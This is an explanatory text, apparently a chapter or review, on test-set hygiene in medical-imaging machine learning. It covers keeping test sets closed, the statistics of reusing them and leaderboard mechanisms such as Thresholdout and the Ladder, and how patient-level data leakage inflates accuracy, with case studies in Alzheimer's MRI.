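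Concealing the test set removes that false lead, but the comparison may still be unfair. If the team tries the 50 versions on validation data instead, it may find one that really is better, but the baseline never had the same chance. Both test scores are then unbiased, but readers can't tell whether the new method won because of its design or the extra tuning. Giving both methods a comparable search fixes this. Wen and colleagues tuned the one setting of their SVM baseline in a ten-fold inner loop within each training set.

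### How Wen and colleagues kept their test set closed

Wen and colleagues wanted to compare four ways of applying convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the usual type of network for images, to brain MRI. The first uses the whole brain. The second uses only two cubes, one around each hippocampus, a structure that AD damages early. The third divides the brain into 36 cubes, or patches, and trains a separate network on each. The fourth classifies individual slices.

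Before the model search, they randomly drew a test set from ADNI of 100 people with AD and 100 cognitively normal people, matched for age and sex. That left 236 people with AD and 230 cognitively normal people from ADNI for training and validation. They checked that the age and sex distributions did not differ significantly between the test set and the remaining data. They also reserved two external test sets, AIBL and OASIS.

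They divided these 466 people into five folds once, with a fixed random seed, and used the same folds in every experiment, so no method could gain an advantage from a more favorable split.

The researchers did an extensive model search, all of it inside the folds. For the whole-brain network, they started with a deliberately oversized design of four convolutional blocks (groups of layers that detect local patterns in an image) and five fully connected layers. They removed fully connected layers until validation accuracy dropped substantially, added a convolutional block, and repeated this until they had seven convolutional blocks and two fully connected layers. They also tested whether to rescale brightness, which of two kinds of preprocessing to use, and whether to train from scratch or start from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct scans).

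They did not always keep the option with the highest score. They chose simple preprocessing, with a validation score of 0.85, over elaborate preprocessing, which scored 0.86. Among the best designs for the whole-brain network, they chose the shallowest. Preferring simpler options when scores are close reduces the influence of luck, because a difference of 0.01 no longer decides the choice between them.

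A team can't use a closed test set to find faulty code while developing a model. Wen and colleagues used artificial scans instead. They copied one OASIS brain scan many times, added random noise and assigned diagnoses at random, so that no valid method could score above 0.50. In a second set, they darkened the left hemisphere for one diagnosis and the right hemisphere for the other, so that any working method should score 1.00. Every method scored 0.50 on the first set and 1.00 on the second.

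Wen and colleagues opened the test sets only after peer review had ended. Reviewers often ask for changes, and authors who already know their test scores will make those changes with the scores in mind. Waiting prevented the reviewers' requests from leading to another round of model selection.

Wen and colleagues then ran only the best model of each approach on the test sets, in one version trained on first visits and another trained on all visits. Across the two tasks, this made 18 versions including the SVMs, each in five copies, one per fold. They also tested one network deliberately trained with leakage. Testing so many models on one set introduces no selection if researchers report them all and change nothing afterwards, as Wen and colleagues did. A reader who quotes only their highest result, however, would introduce selection.

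### What happened to the scores

The table compares each version's average validation score with its average score on the ADNI test set. Telling sMCI from pMCI is the harder task, and Wen and colleagues did not try it with slices.

| Method | Training scans | AD vs CN, validation | AD vs CN, test | sMCI vs pMCI, validation | sMCI vs pMCI, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain CNN | First visits | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
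| Whole-brain CNN | All visits | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Hippocampus CNN | First visits | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Hippocampus CNN | All visits | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Patch CNNs | First visits | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Patch CNNs | All visits | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Slice CNN | First visits | 0.79 | 0.76 | – | – |
| Slice CNN | All visits | 0.74 | 0.74 | – | – |
| SVM | First visits | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
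| SVM | All visits | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

For AD against CN, tuning caused no visible inflation. The eight CNN scores changed by −3 to +3 points, with an average change of zero. For sMCI against pMCI, five of the six CNN scores fell and one stayed the same, with an average drop of about four points. The SVM's scores rose by five and six points.

Some of this difference could be sampling error. With equal numbers of AD and CN patients and similar accuracy on both, the earlier standard error formula also works for balanced accuracy. For 200 test patients and a true accuracy of 0.85, it gives 0.025. The validation scores cover 466 people, so their standard error is smaller, about 0.017. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about three percentage points, so inflation of two or three points in any one AD score could easily go unnoticed.

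Wen and colleagues give the size of the test groups only for AD and CN. If there were also 100 people each with sMCI and pMCI, the difference between validation and test scores on that task would have a standard error of nearly four points. The average drop would then be about one standard error, and the largest, from 0.77 to 0.70, a little under two. Drops in five of the six versions are weaker evidence than they seem, because all six were tested on the same patients. If those patients were unusually hard to classify, every score would fall.

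The SVM's results count against that explanation, since it did better on the same patients. The gap between the SVM and the average CNN shifted by about nine points in the SVM's favour. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the shift would be roughly two and a half standard errors. Selection could explain it, because Wen and colleagues kept the epoch with the best validation score for each CNN. They tuned the SVM in an inner loop, so its validation score should be nearly unbiased.

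But they used the same stopping rule for AD against CN, the task on which they also compared most of their designs, and those scores did not fall on the test set. Selection might still have mattered more for the harder task, where the folds were smaller and each score noisier. For example, the SVM trained on first visits had validation scores from 0.63 to 0.79 across its folds, while the same five classifiers scored between 0.74 and 0.76 on the test set. The comparison of the SVM with the CNNs also stands out only once the results are known, so it deserves less weight than a comparison planned in advance. The data are compatible with a few points of validation overfitting on the harder task, but they don't establish it.

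Wen and colleagues' CNNs had test scores of 0.76 to 0.89 for distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people. The published studies in which they found no leakage reported accuracies of 0.76 to 0.91. Wen and colleagues suggest that their best scores may be lower because they never used their test set to choose a design or setting, but their results do not test this explanation. The highest scores differ by 0.02, about one standard error for a test set of 200, and the studies used different people and preprocessing. For the patch networks, Wen and colleagues offer another explanation: the published methods selected and combined patches in more elaborate ways.

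### A team that changed its model after testing

Authors rarely disclose that test results influenced their model. An exception comes from Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, and the researchers wanted to know whether the answers depend on the visible disease. They took scans, X-rays and colonoscopy images, erased the lesion with editing software, and asked whether the image showed a lesion. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Their main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG):

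ESG = share of erased lesions denied − share of intact lesions denied after the control edit

A model that ignores the image or answers "absent" whenever it detects editing has an ESG of zero. Nine commercial models scored between 0.269 and 0.470 on the main test of 507 cases. MedScope-4B, a small model the researchers trained on edited images, scored 0.758.

Gurram and colleagues disclose that they had already run development versions of MedScope-4B on the main test and on four external datasets. These versions falsely detected lesions in healthy images, missed lesions in the external data, and did poorly on chest X-rays and small lesions. The researchers changed the training in response, but did not record how many versions they had tested.

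To get a cleaner result, they assembled two new test sets and ran no model on them until MedScope-4B was final. The table includes Google's gemini-4-argon, the commercial model with the highest ESG on the main test.

| Test set | Cases | Used during development? | ESG of MedScope-4B | ESG of gemini-4-argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 507 | Yes | 0.758 | 0.470 |
| Earlier external datasets | 169 | Yes | 0.597 | 0.370 |
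| New internal set | 76 | No | 0.472 | 0.056 |
| New external set | 316 | No | 0.393 | 0.435 |

MedScope-4B scored lower on the new sets, but the drop does not measure the effect of the earlier testing, because the images also differ. The new internal set consists entirely of chest X-rays, and gemini-4-argon did far worse on it than MedScope-4B. On the new external set, gemini-4-argon scored almost as high as on the main test, while MedScope-4B's score fell by almost half. One reason is that MedScope-4B's first training stage included only four X-rays of a collapsed lung. The external set contains 48, and MedScope-4B answered "absent" to all of them.

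Lucky selection can explain little of MedScope-4B's main-test result. Its ESG has a standard error of about 0.03. If the researchers had chosen the best of 50 equally good versions whose errors had a correlation of 0.75, the winner's score would be about 0.03 too high, far less than its 0.288 lead over gemini-4-argon. The greater concern is that they fixed weaknesses they had found using these test images. Such fixes may improve the model, but mostly on similar images, so the main-test score is a poor guide to its performance on other kinds of images.

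The same thing happened later in the project, and Gurram and colleagues handled it well. They tested MedScope-4B on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each with one image showing a polyp and one without, and it did no better than the model they had started from. So they designed a new version. Before training it or downloading the new test data, they fixed a test on 116 pairs from a hospital that had played no part in development. The new version scored 0.612 on this test, and MedScope-4B scored 0.422.

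### What to write down before opening the test set

A written plan lets others check later whether a choice came before or after the test. Its first item is the split, saved as a file that lists the patients in each set, along with the random seed and the rules for excluding scans. If the team dates the file and never edits it, nobody can move patients between sets afterwards without leaving a trace.

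The plan also needs a rule for choosing the final model, specific enough to leave little to decide once the results are in. Gurram and colleagues trained MedScope-4B in three stages. Before building the training data, they wrote that they would keep the third-stage model if its validation score was at most 0.02 below the second stage's and its rate of false findings on healthy images was at most two percentage points higher. The third stage met both conditions. Its score was 0.613, against 0.610 for the second stage, and it had false findings on 7.7% of healthy images, against 12.7%.

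The choices about measurement should also be written down beforehand: one primary metric, the cut-off, the method for calculating uncertainty, any subgroups, and the baselines with the amount of tuning each will receive. Gurram and colleagues' study shows why the list should include baselines. For some analyses they used only three of the nine commercial models, which they picked after running all nine on the main test, and they did not record why. The three include the strongest model on that test, which limits the harm, but a sentence written beforehand would have made the reason for the choice clear.

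A team should also decide in advance what to do if something goes wrong. Gurram and colleagues planned a secondary test on 200 pairs of chest X-rays, but a faulty check for duplicates removed 156 of them. They fixed the check, ran the test again and labelled the corrected test as unplanned. A team that repairs a real fault after opening its test set can likewise report both results and label the second as unplanned. If the repair changes the model, the team needs new test patients to get an unbiased score.

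Preregistration means depositing a dated plan, usually in a public registry, before seeing the results. The cerebral palsy study described earlier did this for its features, processing steps and algorithms. Gurram and colleagues kept a dated plan in their own public repository, but they wrote it during the study, adding each rule once earlier results were known. This is weaker evidence than an outside registry, though it still lets readers spot departures from the plan. For their last model, they planned to report a majority vote of three training runs. They reported the first run instead, because they had specified the test at the new hospital for that run, and gave the vote alongside it. The first run scored 0.612, the vote 0.586 and each of the other two runs 0.578.

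### What the reporting guidelines ask for

In the 2024 version of CLAIM, the checklist for AI in medical imaging, Tejani and colleagues ask authors to state their hypothesis in advance, to limit "post hoc data dredging". Authors should explain how they divided the data into training, validation and test sets and how they chose the size of the test set. They should also report which hyperparameters they varied, over what range and with what search strategy, and how they chose the model they tested on the held-out set. Tejani and colleagues also ask for a reference to the full study protocol and, where applicable, registration as a clinical trial.

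Researchers must register a clinical trial by the time the first patient enrols. That rule doesn't fit a study of scans that ADNI collected years ago, so the nearest equivalent is a dated plan written before the model search.

The other guideline covers medical prediction models whether or not they use images. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), whose 27-item checklist replaces the 2015 version, defines evaluation data as distinct from the data used to train a model, tune its hyperparameters or select it, with no participants in common between training and evaluation. By that definition, scans are no longer evaluation data once a team has changed its network because of the results on them, even if the network never trained on them.

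Reviews that applied CLAIM to published studies found large gaps. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* (2021) covers CNNs for diagnosing cancer. Half of the studies it reviewed documented no more than two sets of data, so their reported results may come from validation or even training scans. In *Automated brain tumor identification using magnetic resonance imaging* (2022), 144 of 234 studies specified how they divided their data, and none reported a sample size calculation.

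Registration is even rarer. Only two of the 34 imaging studies in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* (2026) reported it. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026), a review of AI for detecting disease around dental implants, found no study that was registered or had an accessible protocol. The studies did, however, consistently describe how they had selected their models.

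None of the 44 items in the CLAIM checklist requires researchers to report when they first opened the test set or how many times they ran a model on it. A team could tune its network on the test set for months, describe its data and training accurately, and still complete every item without mentioning those earlier runs.

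## How often can the same test set be reused?

If a test set can be used only once, a team that wants to improve its network next year needs new test patients, and scans with a reliable diagnosis are scarce. The harm from testing repeatedly on the same patients depends much less on the number of tests than on whether the researchers saw earlier scores before they designed the later models.

### Models fixed in advance

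Suppose a team writes down a list of k models before opening the test set and then tests them all. It wants to know how far the worst of the k scores could be from the truth. For a single model and n test patients, Hoeffding's inequality says that the score will be more than ε away from the true accuracy with a probability of at most 2 × exp(−2ε²n). The probability that this happens to at least one of k models is at most k times as large, which is the union bound. If the team accepts a total risk of δ, solving for ε gives:

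largest error = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 200 patients and a 5% risk, the largest error is 9.6 percentage points for one model, 14.4 for 100 models and 18.0 for 10,000. Testing a hundred times as many models adds only four or five points because the number of models, k, appears inside a logarithm.

These limits are wider than the average inflation calculated earlier for the best of k models because they cover the worst error among all the models, whatever the models' accuracies and however similar their mistakes. They assume independent test cases, so n should be the number of people, not scans or slices.

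### Models designed after seeing earlier scores

The formula fails when test scores influence the later models. In an extreme example, a researcher has 200 test scans, half from people with AD and half from cognitively normal people. The researcher can't see the diagnoses, but a server returns the accuracy of any set of 200 labels. Instead of using a network, the researcher creates 100 random sets of labels to submit, tossing a coin for every scan in each set.

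Their scores vary around 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. One labelling might have 107 correct labels and another 94. The researcher flips every label in each labelling that scored below half, so the one with 94 correct labels now has 106. The labellings are then right on 52.8% of the scans on average.

The researcher then takes a majority vote on each scan. On average, 52.8 of the 100 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of about five, so the majority is right on about 71% of the scans. On new scans, the votes are still coin tosses, so the majority is right half the time.

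Each labelling's advantage over chance is proportional to 1/√n, and a vote among k labellings multiplies that advantage by roughly √k. When k is much smaller than n, the result is approximately:

accuracy on the reused test set = 0.5 + √(k/n) / π

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proved that the error from this kind of attack grows like √(k/n). Their version discards the labellings that score below 50% instead of flipping them, and would give about 65% in this example.

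The vote's score is 21 points too high, although the formula for 101 models fixed in advance allows an error of only 14.4. The researcher could not have listed the vote beforehand, because it depends on which labellings had to be flipped. There are 2^100 possible combinations of flips, and a valid union bound has to cover the vote that each one produces. Replacing k with 2^k in the formula makes the logarithm roughly proportional to k, so the largest error grows like √(k/n).

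| Test cases | Largest error, 1 fixed model | Largest error, 100 fixed models | Largest error, 10,000 fixed models | Score of the vote among 100 random labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 points | 14.4 points | 18.0 points | 71% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 6.4 points | 8.0 points | 60% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 53% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 1.1 points | 51% |

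Choosing parts of a model by their test results can inflate its test score, even when the data contain nothing to learn. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 measurements per case, all random. The analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined the 500 strongest into one classifier and scored it on the same test set. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate, although no classifier could truly exceed 50%. A team that averages several networks and keeps only those that raised the test score does much the same thing.

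### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a solution called Thresholdout, a program that stands between the researcher and the test set. The researcher can use the training data freely but has to ask the program for every test score. For each model, the program works as follows:

1. It compares the model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training accuracy. The researcher learns only that the test accuracy is close to it.
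3. If they differ by more, it returns the test accuracy with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The program also adds random noise to the threshold, so the researcher can't find the exact test score by submitting slightly different models until the answer changes. The noise provides differential privacy, which means that replacing any one test patient would barely change the probability of any answer. If researchers can't learn much about individual test patients, they can't fit a model to them.

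In the simulation with random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting but gave less precise answers. With a threshold of 0.04, its answers could be off by about four percentage points even when it had detected no overfitting.

The mathematical guarantee needs far more test cases. Suppose a team wants to evaluate 100 models, allows for ten cases of overfitting, and wants every estimate to be within 10 points of the true value with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues' theorem would require nearly 14 million test cases. A hospital with 200 test patients could not rely on that guarantee, although Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use and used looser ones in their simulation.

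A deep network that has nearly memorised its training scans might score 99% on them and 80% on the test set, so almost every query would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if another estimate replaces the training accuracy, so a team could use validation accuracy, which is usually much closer to the test accuracy.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows each entrant's best score. The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a step of 0.02, an entrant whose models score 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.84 sees 0.80 three times and then 0.84.

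This stops the majority-vote attack because most random labellings give the entrant no new information. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so it can rise by 0.02 at most 50 times, however many models the entrant submits. There are therefore far fewer possible sequences of answers, and far fewer models that those answers could lead to. Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and n test cases, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which rises very slowly with k.

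The entrant does not see the exact score of any model that was not a clear improvement. The guarantee is also weak for small test sets. For 100 submissions and 95% confidence, even with the best choice of step, the error could still be as large as about nine points with 50,000 test cases. With 200 cases the limit rises to about 57 points, which is too large to be useful.

A second version uses no fixed step and releases a score if the new model improves on the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. If exactly one of the two models is right on 8% of 200 patients, as in the earlier example of correlated errors, the new model has to beat the old one by about two points, or four patients.

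Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings were very close to the originals, and the differences were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the test showed mainly that the Ladder does little harm.

The Ladder has a serious weakness on small medical datasets. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) adapted it to numeric predictions and then attacked it. Their attacker submits one model for each available measurement and notes which one last raised the displayed score. The attacker keeps that measurement in the model and tries adding each of the others in turn. In every round, the attacker finds another measurement that happens to fit the leaderboard patients.

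They first ran the attack on simulated data with 120 cases, about 40 of which were used to compute leaderboard scores, and 1,000 measurements unrelated to the outcome. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, when the expected error on new data was about 1. They then used MRI measurements from 628 ADNI samples to predict shuffled scores from a cognitive test, and the overfitting again increased with every round. Their solution was to add noise to each released score by computing it on random resamples of the leaderboard data. Limiting submissions would also have stopped the attack.

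### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

The theory describes the worst case. Around 2019, several groups checked how much overfitting had occurred on heavily reused test sets and found surprisingly little.

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. The most accurate one fell from 83% to 72%.

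Recht and colleagues concluded that ten years of tuning on one test set probably did not cause this drop in accuracy. If it had, later models should have lost more, because their designers had seen more test results. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old photographs came with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one.

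Recht and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that the new photographs were slightly harder. Both collections relied on crowd workers to decide whether a photograph showed a given object. The researchers built three versions of the new test set, all with correct labels, that differed in how often workers had selected the photographs. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version closest to the original selection rate, 3.2 points lower on the second, and 2.1 points higher on the photographs that workers had selected most often. Small differences in how people choose images could therefore account for a drop of this size. The researchers say they can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

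Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it usually splits the test data at random. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) analysed 120 competitions, including 34 scored by accuracy. In nearly all of the 34, public and private accuracies agreed closely, typically differing by less than one percentage point even among the top tenth of submissions. The differences were often larger than chance alone would produce, especially for the top submissions, but with many thousands of test cases even a tiny difference is statistically detectable.

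Individual teams can still overfit. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public ranking in a Kaggle contest on particle physics finished eighth on the private data. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on 75 Kaggle competitions, uses the private rankings because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores.

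One reason the effects are generally small is that researchers build similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.6 in the formula used earlier, which reduces the expected inflation by more than a third. Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers unknowingly follow the Ladder when they only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best.

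### Test sets of a few hundred patients

These findings are reassuring for test sets with tens of thousands of cases, but they don't apply to small medical ones. If researchers tested 1,000 models that were all truly 80% accurate, with a correlation of r = 0.6 between their scores, the best score would be about 0.4 percentage points too high on 50,000 cases and 5.8 points too high on 200 patients. The ImageNet researchers may have been no more careful than anyone else, since reusing a test set that large inflates the best score only slightly.

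The Kaggle exceptions support this. Apart from a competition with an irregular split, Roelofs and colleagues found two competitions with large gaps among the top submissions. One had a public test set of only 90 cases. The other had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from only seven people.

*Machine learning for medical imaging*, the 2022 review by Varoquaux and Cheplygina quoted earlier, compared public and private scores in eight Kaggle competitions on medical images. In most of them, the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top tenth was smaller than the usual variation between public and private scores. In a competition on outlining collapsed lungs in X-rays, scores were worse on the private data by more than the winner's lead. Much of the apparent progress at the top was therefore too small to distinguish from noise, even in competitions with substantial prizes and hidden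 final data.

These competitions don't show how much repeated testing has inflated results on a typical set of 200 brain scans. To measure that directly, researchers would need a new sample of patients from the same clinics, diagnosed in the same way. A drop in accuracy at a different hospital could come from a different scanner or patient population, just as the drop on ImageNet probably came from harder photographs.

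### When a whole field shares one cohort

A test set can be overused even if each team uses it only once. Suppose 50 teams each test one network on the same 200 ADNI participants, and every network has a true accuracy of 85%. If the networks' scores are correlated at r = 0.6, the best of the 50 would average about 89%. The team that reports that score has followed the rules, but other researchers who treat it as the state of the art are choosing the best of 50 results.

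Reusing a test set can do more damage once researchers read the published scores, adopt the designs that did well and test their modifications on the same people. The field is then designing models after seeing earlier test scores. Teams usually draw their own test sets from a public cohort, which reduces this effect because the sets overlap only partly. However, one team's test patients are often another team's training patients, so a borrowed design may already reflect results on people the borrowing team has set aside for testing.

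Restricting the answers that each team receives would help less than it seems. The guarantee in *The Ladder* covers one entrant with one account. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed under the Ladder mechanism grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem arises when 50 laboratories share their findings, because together they are much like one entrant with 50 accounts.

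A team can also inherit such choices by downloading a pre-trained network. *NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) documents a case involving a system of AI agents that chooses among nine pre-trained models to analyse recordings of brain activity. The team found no overlap between its three test datasets and any model's pre-training data. But the developers of one model, BrainOmni, had used one of the three, an Alzheimer's dataset, as a benchmark, so they could see results on 65 of its 88 participants while making design choices.

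Liu and colleagues kept BrainOmni's weights frozen and used a different task, with three diagnoses instead of two, but they still don't call the model fully naive to the dataset. In a rerun with enough computing time, BrainOmni scored higher on the Alzheimer's data than any other model had in its first round. It also ranked first in the initial round on a Parkinson's dataset, where the check had found no such exposure. This suggests that being designed with the Alzheimer's benchmark in view doesn't fully explain its success there, but the comparison can't show how much the exposure helped.

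Checking a list of pre-training datasets will not reveal this problem, because the test set influenced the model through the developers' decisions. A team also needs to check which benchmarks the developers reported. The safest test uses only patients whose data became available after the checkpoint was released.

### Keeping test data out of researchers' hands

Kaggle hides the test labels but gives entrants the test images. Some medical challenges hide both. FOMO25, a 2025 competition for networks pre-trained on brain MRI, used private scans from several Danish hospitals. Teams packaged each finished network in a container, a file with all the software needed to run it. The organisers ran the containers on a secure cluster without general internet access, so the teams never handled the scans (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*, 2026).

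The organisers split these scans into about 20% for validation and 80% for testing, which gave 80 validation scans and 320 test scans for recognising strokes. Teams could submit to the validation set as often as they liked, and they submitted 322 containers in total. They could use the test set only once per task and track, with separate tracks for networks pre-trained on a prescribed dataset and networks pre-trained on any data. Overfitting to the validation leaderboard could therefore lead a team to submit a worse network, but it could not inflate that network's test score.

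Limiting each team to one submission doesn't remove luck from the choice of winner. The two best stroke networks had AUCs of 0.789 and 0.782, each with a standard error of about 0.026. Munk and colleagues recommend reading the results as tiers of similar performance rather than exact ranks. The organisers also made one small selection on the test data when they ran two configurations of their baseline, a standard segmentation model, and reported the one that did better. This favours the baseline, so it can't explain why some entrants beat it.

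Hidden test data can also become less reliable when successive competitions reuse it. The FOMO25 results include an analysis of which pre-training methods did best on each task. If a later edition used the same Danish scans, teams could use those results to choose their methods without ever seeing a scan.

A large permanent collection can support repeated evaluations without using the same patients every time. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US archive that began with images of COVID-19 patients, publishes most of its data for developers to train on and sequesters about a fifth, which they can't download, for independent testing. Since the archive is much larger than a typical test set, its staff can draw different patients for different evaluations.

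The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses reuse in its guidance on computer-assisted detection devices for radiology, which it reissued in 2022. Companies often update their software and would like to test each version on the same cases. The FDA does not forbid this, but it recommends that the company draw its test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time, retire images from outdated equipment, and set a small fixed limit on how often it uses each case. It also recommends that only the team responsible for the regulatory assessment have access to the data, and that the developers receive at most summary results.

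The FDA recommends a limit on how often a test set is reused but does not say what the limit should be. No single number would suit both a test set of 200 patients and one of 20,000. The FDA also recommends logging every access to the test data, recording who accessed them, the test conditions and the summary results.

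## How do scans of one patient end up in both training and test data?

A test score is misleading if patients in the test set are also in the training set, even if the team fixed the test set in advance, kept it hidden and used it only once. The overlap may come from code that splits the data by image instead of by patient, or from copies that were already in the dataset when the team downloaded it.

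### Slices, visits, altered copies and duplicates

In a slice-level split, a team cuts its 3D scans into slices, pools them and divides the pool at random. Nearly every test slice then comes from a person who also has slices in the training set. Suppose each person contributes eight slices and a fifth of the pool goes to the test set. A test slice has no match in the training set only if the person's other seven slices also go to the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2^7, or one in 78,000. A subject-level split avoids the problem by assigning people to sets at random and keeping all of each person's scans in the same set.

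Teams that use whole 3D scans can also put the same person in both sets if some people were scanned at more than one visit. If someone has four scans and the team randomly assigns 80% of all scans to training, a test scan has a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.2^3) of having at least one of the other three in the training set. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bäckström and colleagues split a dataset with repeat visits both by image and by person. Accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with the split by image.

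Even with one scan per person, a team can cause leakage by processing its data before splitting them, which is called a late split. Augmentation, for example, adds altered copies of each scan, such as mirror images and slightly rotated versions, to give a network more to learn from. If the team augments before splitting, the training set may contain a rotated copy of a test scan. Splitting first and augmenting only the training scans prevents this.

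Selecting features before the split leaks the test patients' diagnoses instead of their scans. Suppose a team has 10,000 measurements from each of 200 people, 100 with AD and 100 without, and the measurements are pure noise. The team picks the 20 measurements that differ most between the two groups, then sets 40 people aside for testing and trains a classifier on the rest. The classifier will correctly classify more than 80% of the test group, because the team chose measurements that happened to separate those people too. Pre-training a network before the split also causes leakage if some of the scans it trains on end up in the test set, even if it never uses the diagnoses.

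Large public collections are often built from older ones, so the same scan can appear in more than one. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, compared about 565,000 3D scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 images. For example, one set of liver scans has been released under two names, in versions that overlap. Two larger collections include it, and a third includes both of those collections. A team that trains on one collection and tests on another may believe it has an external test set when the two share patients.

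### How a network benefits from recognising a person

Brains differ enough that a scan can identify a person. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) used four methods to remove the face from brain scans, and comparing brain features still re-identified people 66 to 73% of the time.

A network can therefore associate a person's anatomy with a diagnosis, as in the earlier example of the woman scanned at four visits. This helps it classify her other images, but not anyone else's.

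Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, tested this explanation on EEG recordings. They cut each recording into two-second segments and trained a network to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Test accuracy was 99.8% when they split the segments at random, but 53.0%, no better than chance, when they split them by person.

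Their second task was to find the segments that contained an epileptic seizure. Every patient in this dataset had segments with and without a seizure, so the network could not detect a seizure just by recognising the patient. Accuracy was 79.1% with the random split and 65.1% with the split by person, a smaller gap than in the first task. Brookshire and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned a different seizure pattern for each patient.

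Scanners also leave traces in images, such as characteristic noise and brightness. All the slices from one visit share these traces, which makes it easier for a model to recognise the patient. If most patients with a disease come from one hospital, a model can also predict the disease from the traces alone. *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (2019) reports a classifier that distinguished men's brains from women's with 82.6% accuracy when two studies contributed similar mixes of people, and with 94.6% accuracy when all the women came from one study and all the men from the other.

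A subject-level split does not prevent this, because new patients from the same hospital have the same traces in their scans. It is also hard to say what the traces consist of. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the output of a brain-MRI network reveals where a scan was made even before any pre-training, but it defines a site as a combination of the scanner, its settings and the people recruited there.

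### Leakage in Alzheimer's studies

Wen and colleagues found clear evidence of leakage in six of the 32 studies they reviewed. They could not rule it out in ten more, whose papers did not describe the procedure well enough. Of the six, five had put images of one person in more than one set, three had split the data too late, and three had no independent test set. Several had more than one of these faults. Studies based on slices did particularly badly, and only one of the 11 had neither suspected leakage nor a misleading measure of accuracy.

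Eleven of the 16 suspect studies classified people as having Alzheimer's disease or being cognitively normal, and six of those reported accuracies of 0.96 or more. None of the studies without detected leakage exceeded 0.91 on this task. Two later teams ran the published code of one suspect study, which had reported an accuracy of 0.99, and both got 0.82.

Published studies differ in too many ways for such comparisons to isolate the effect of leakage, so Wen and colleagues also introduced leakage deliberately. They kept their slice-based network and the same 466 people, but divided the training and validation data by slice. They then tested the trained network on their three closed test sets, which contained other people.

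| How they split the training and validation data | Validation | ADNI test | AIBL test | OASIS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By person | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| By slice | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The slice-level split gave a perfect validation score in all five folds. On new people from ADNI, the same networks had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.76 for networks trained on properly split data. Leakage therefore inflated the validation score by 25 points but did much less harm to the networks. The one-point difference on the ADNI test set is well within its standard error of about three points.

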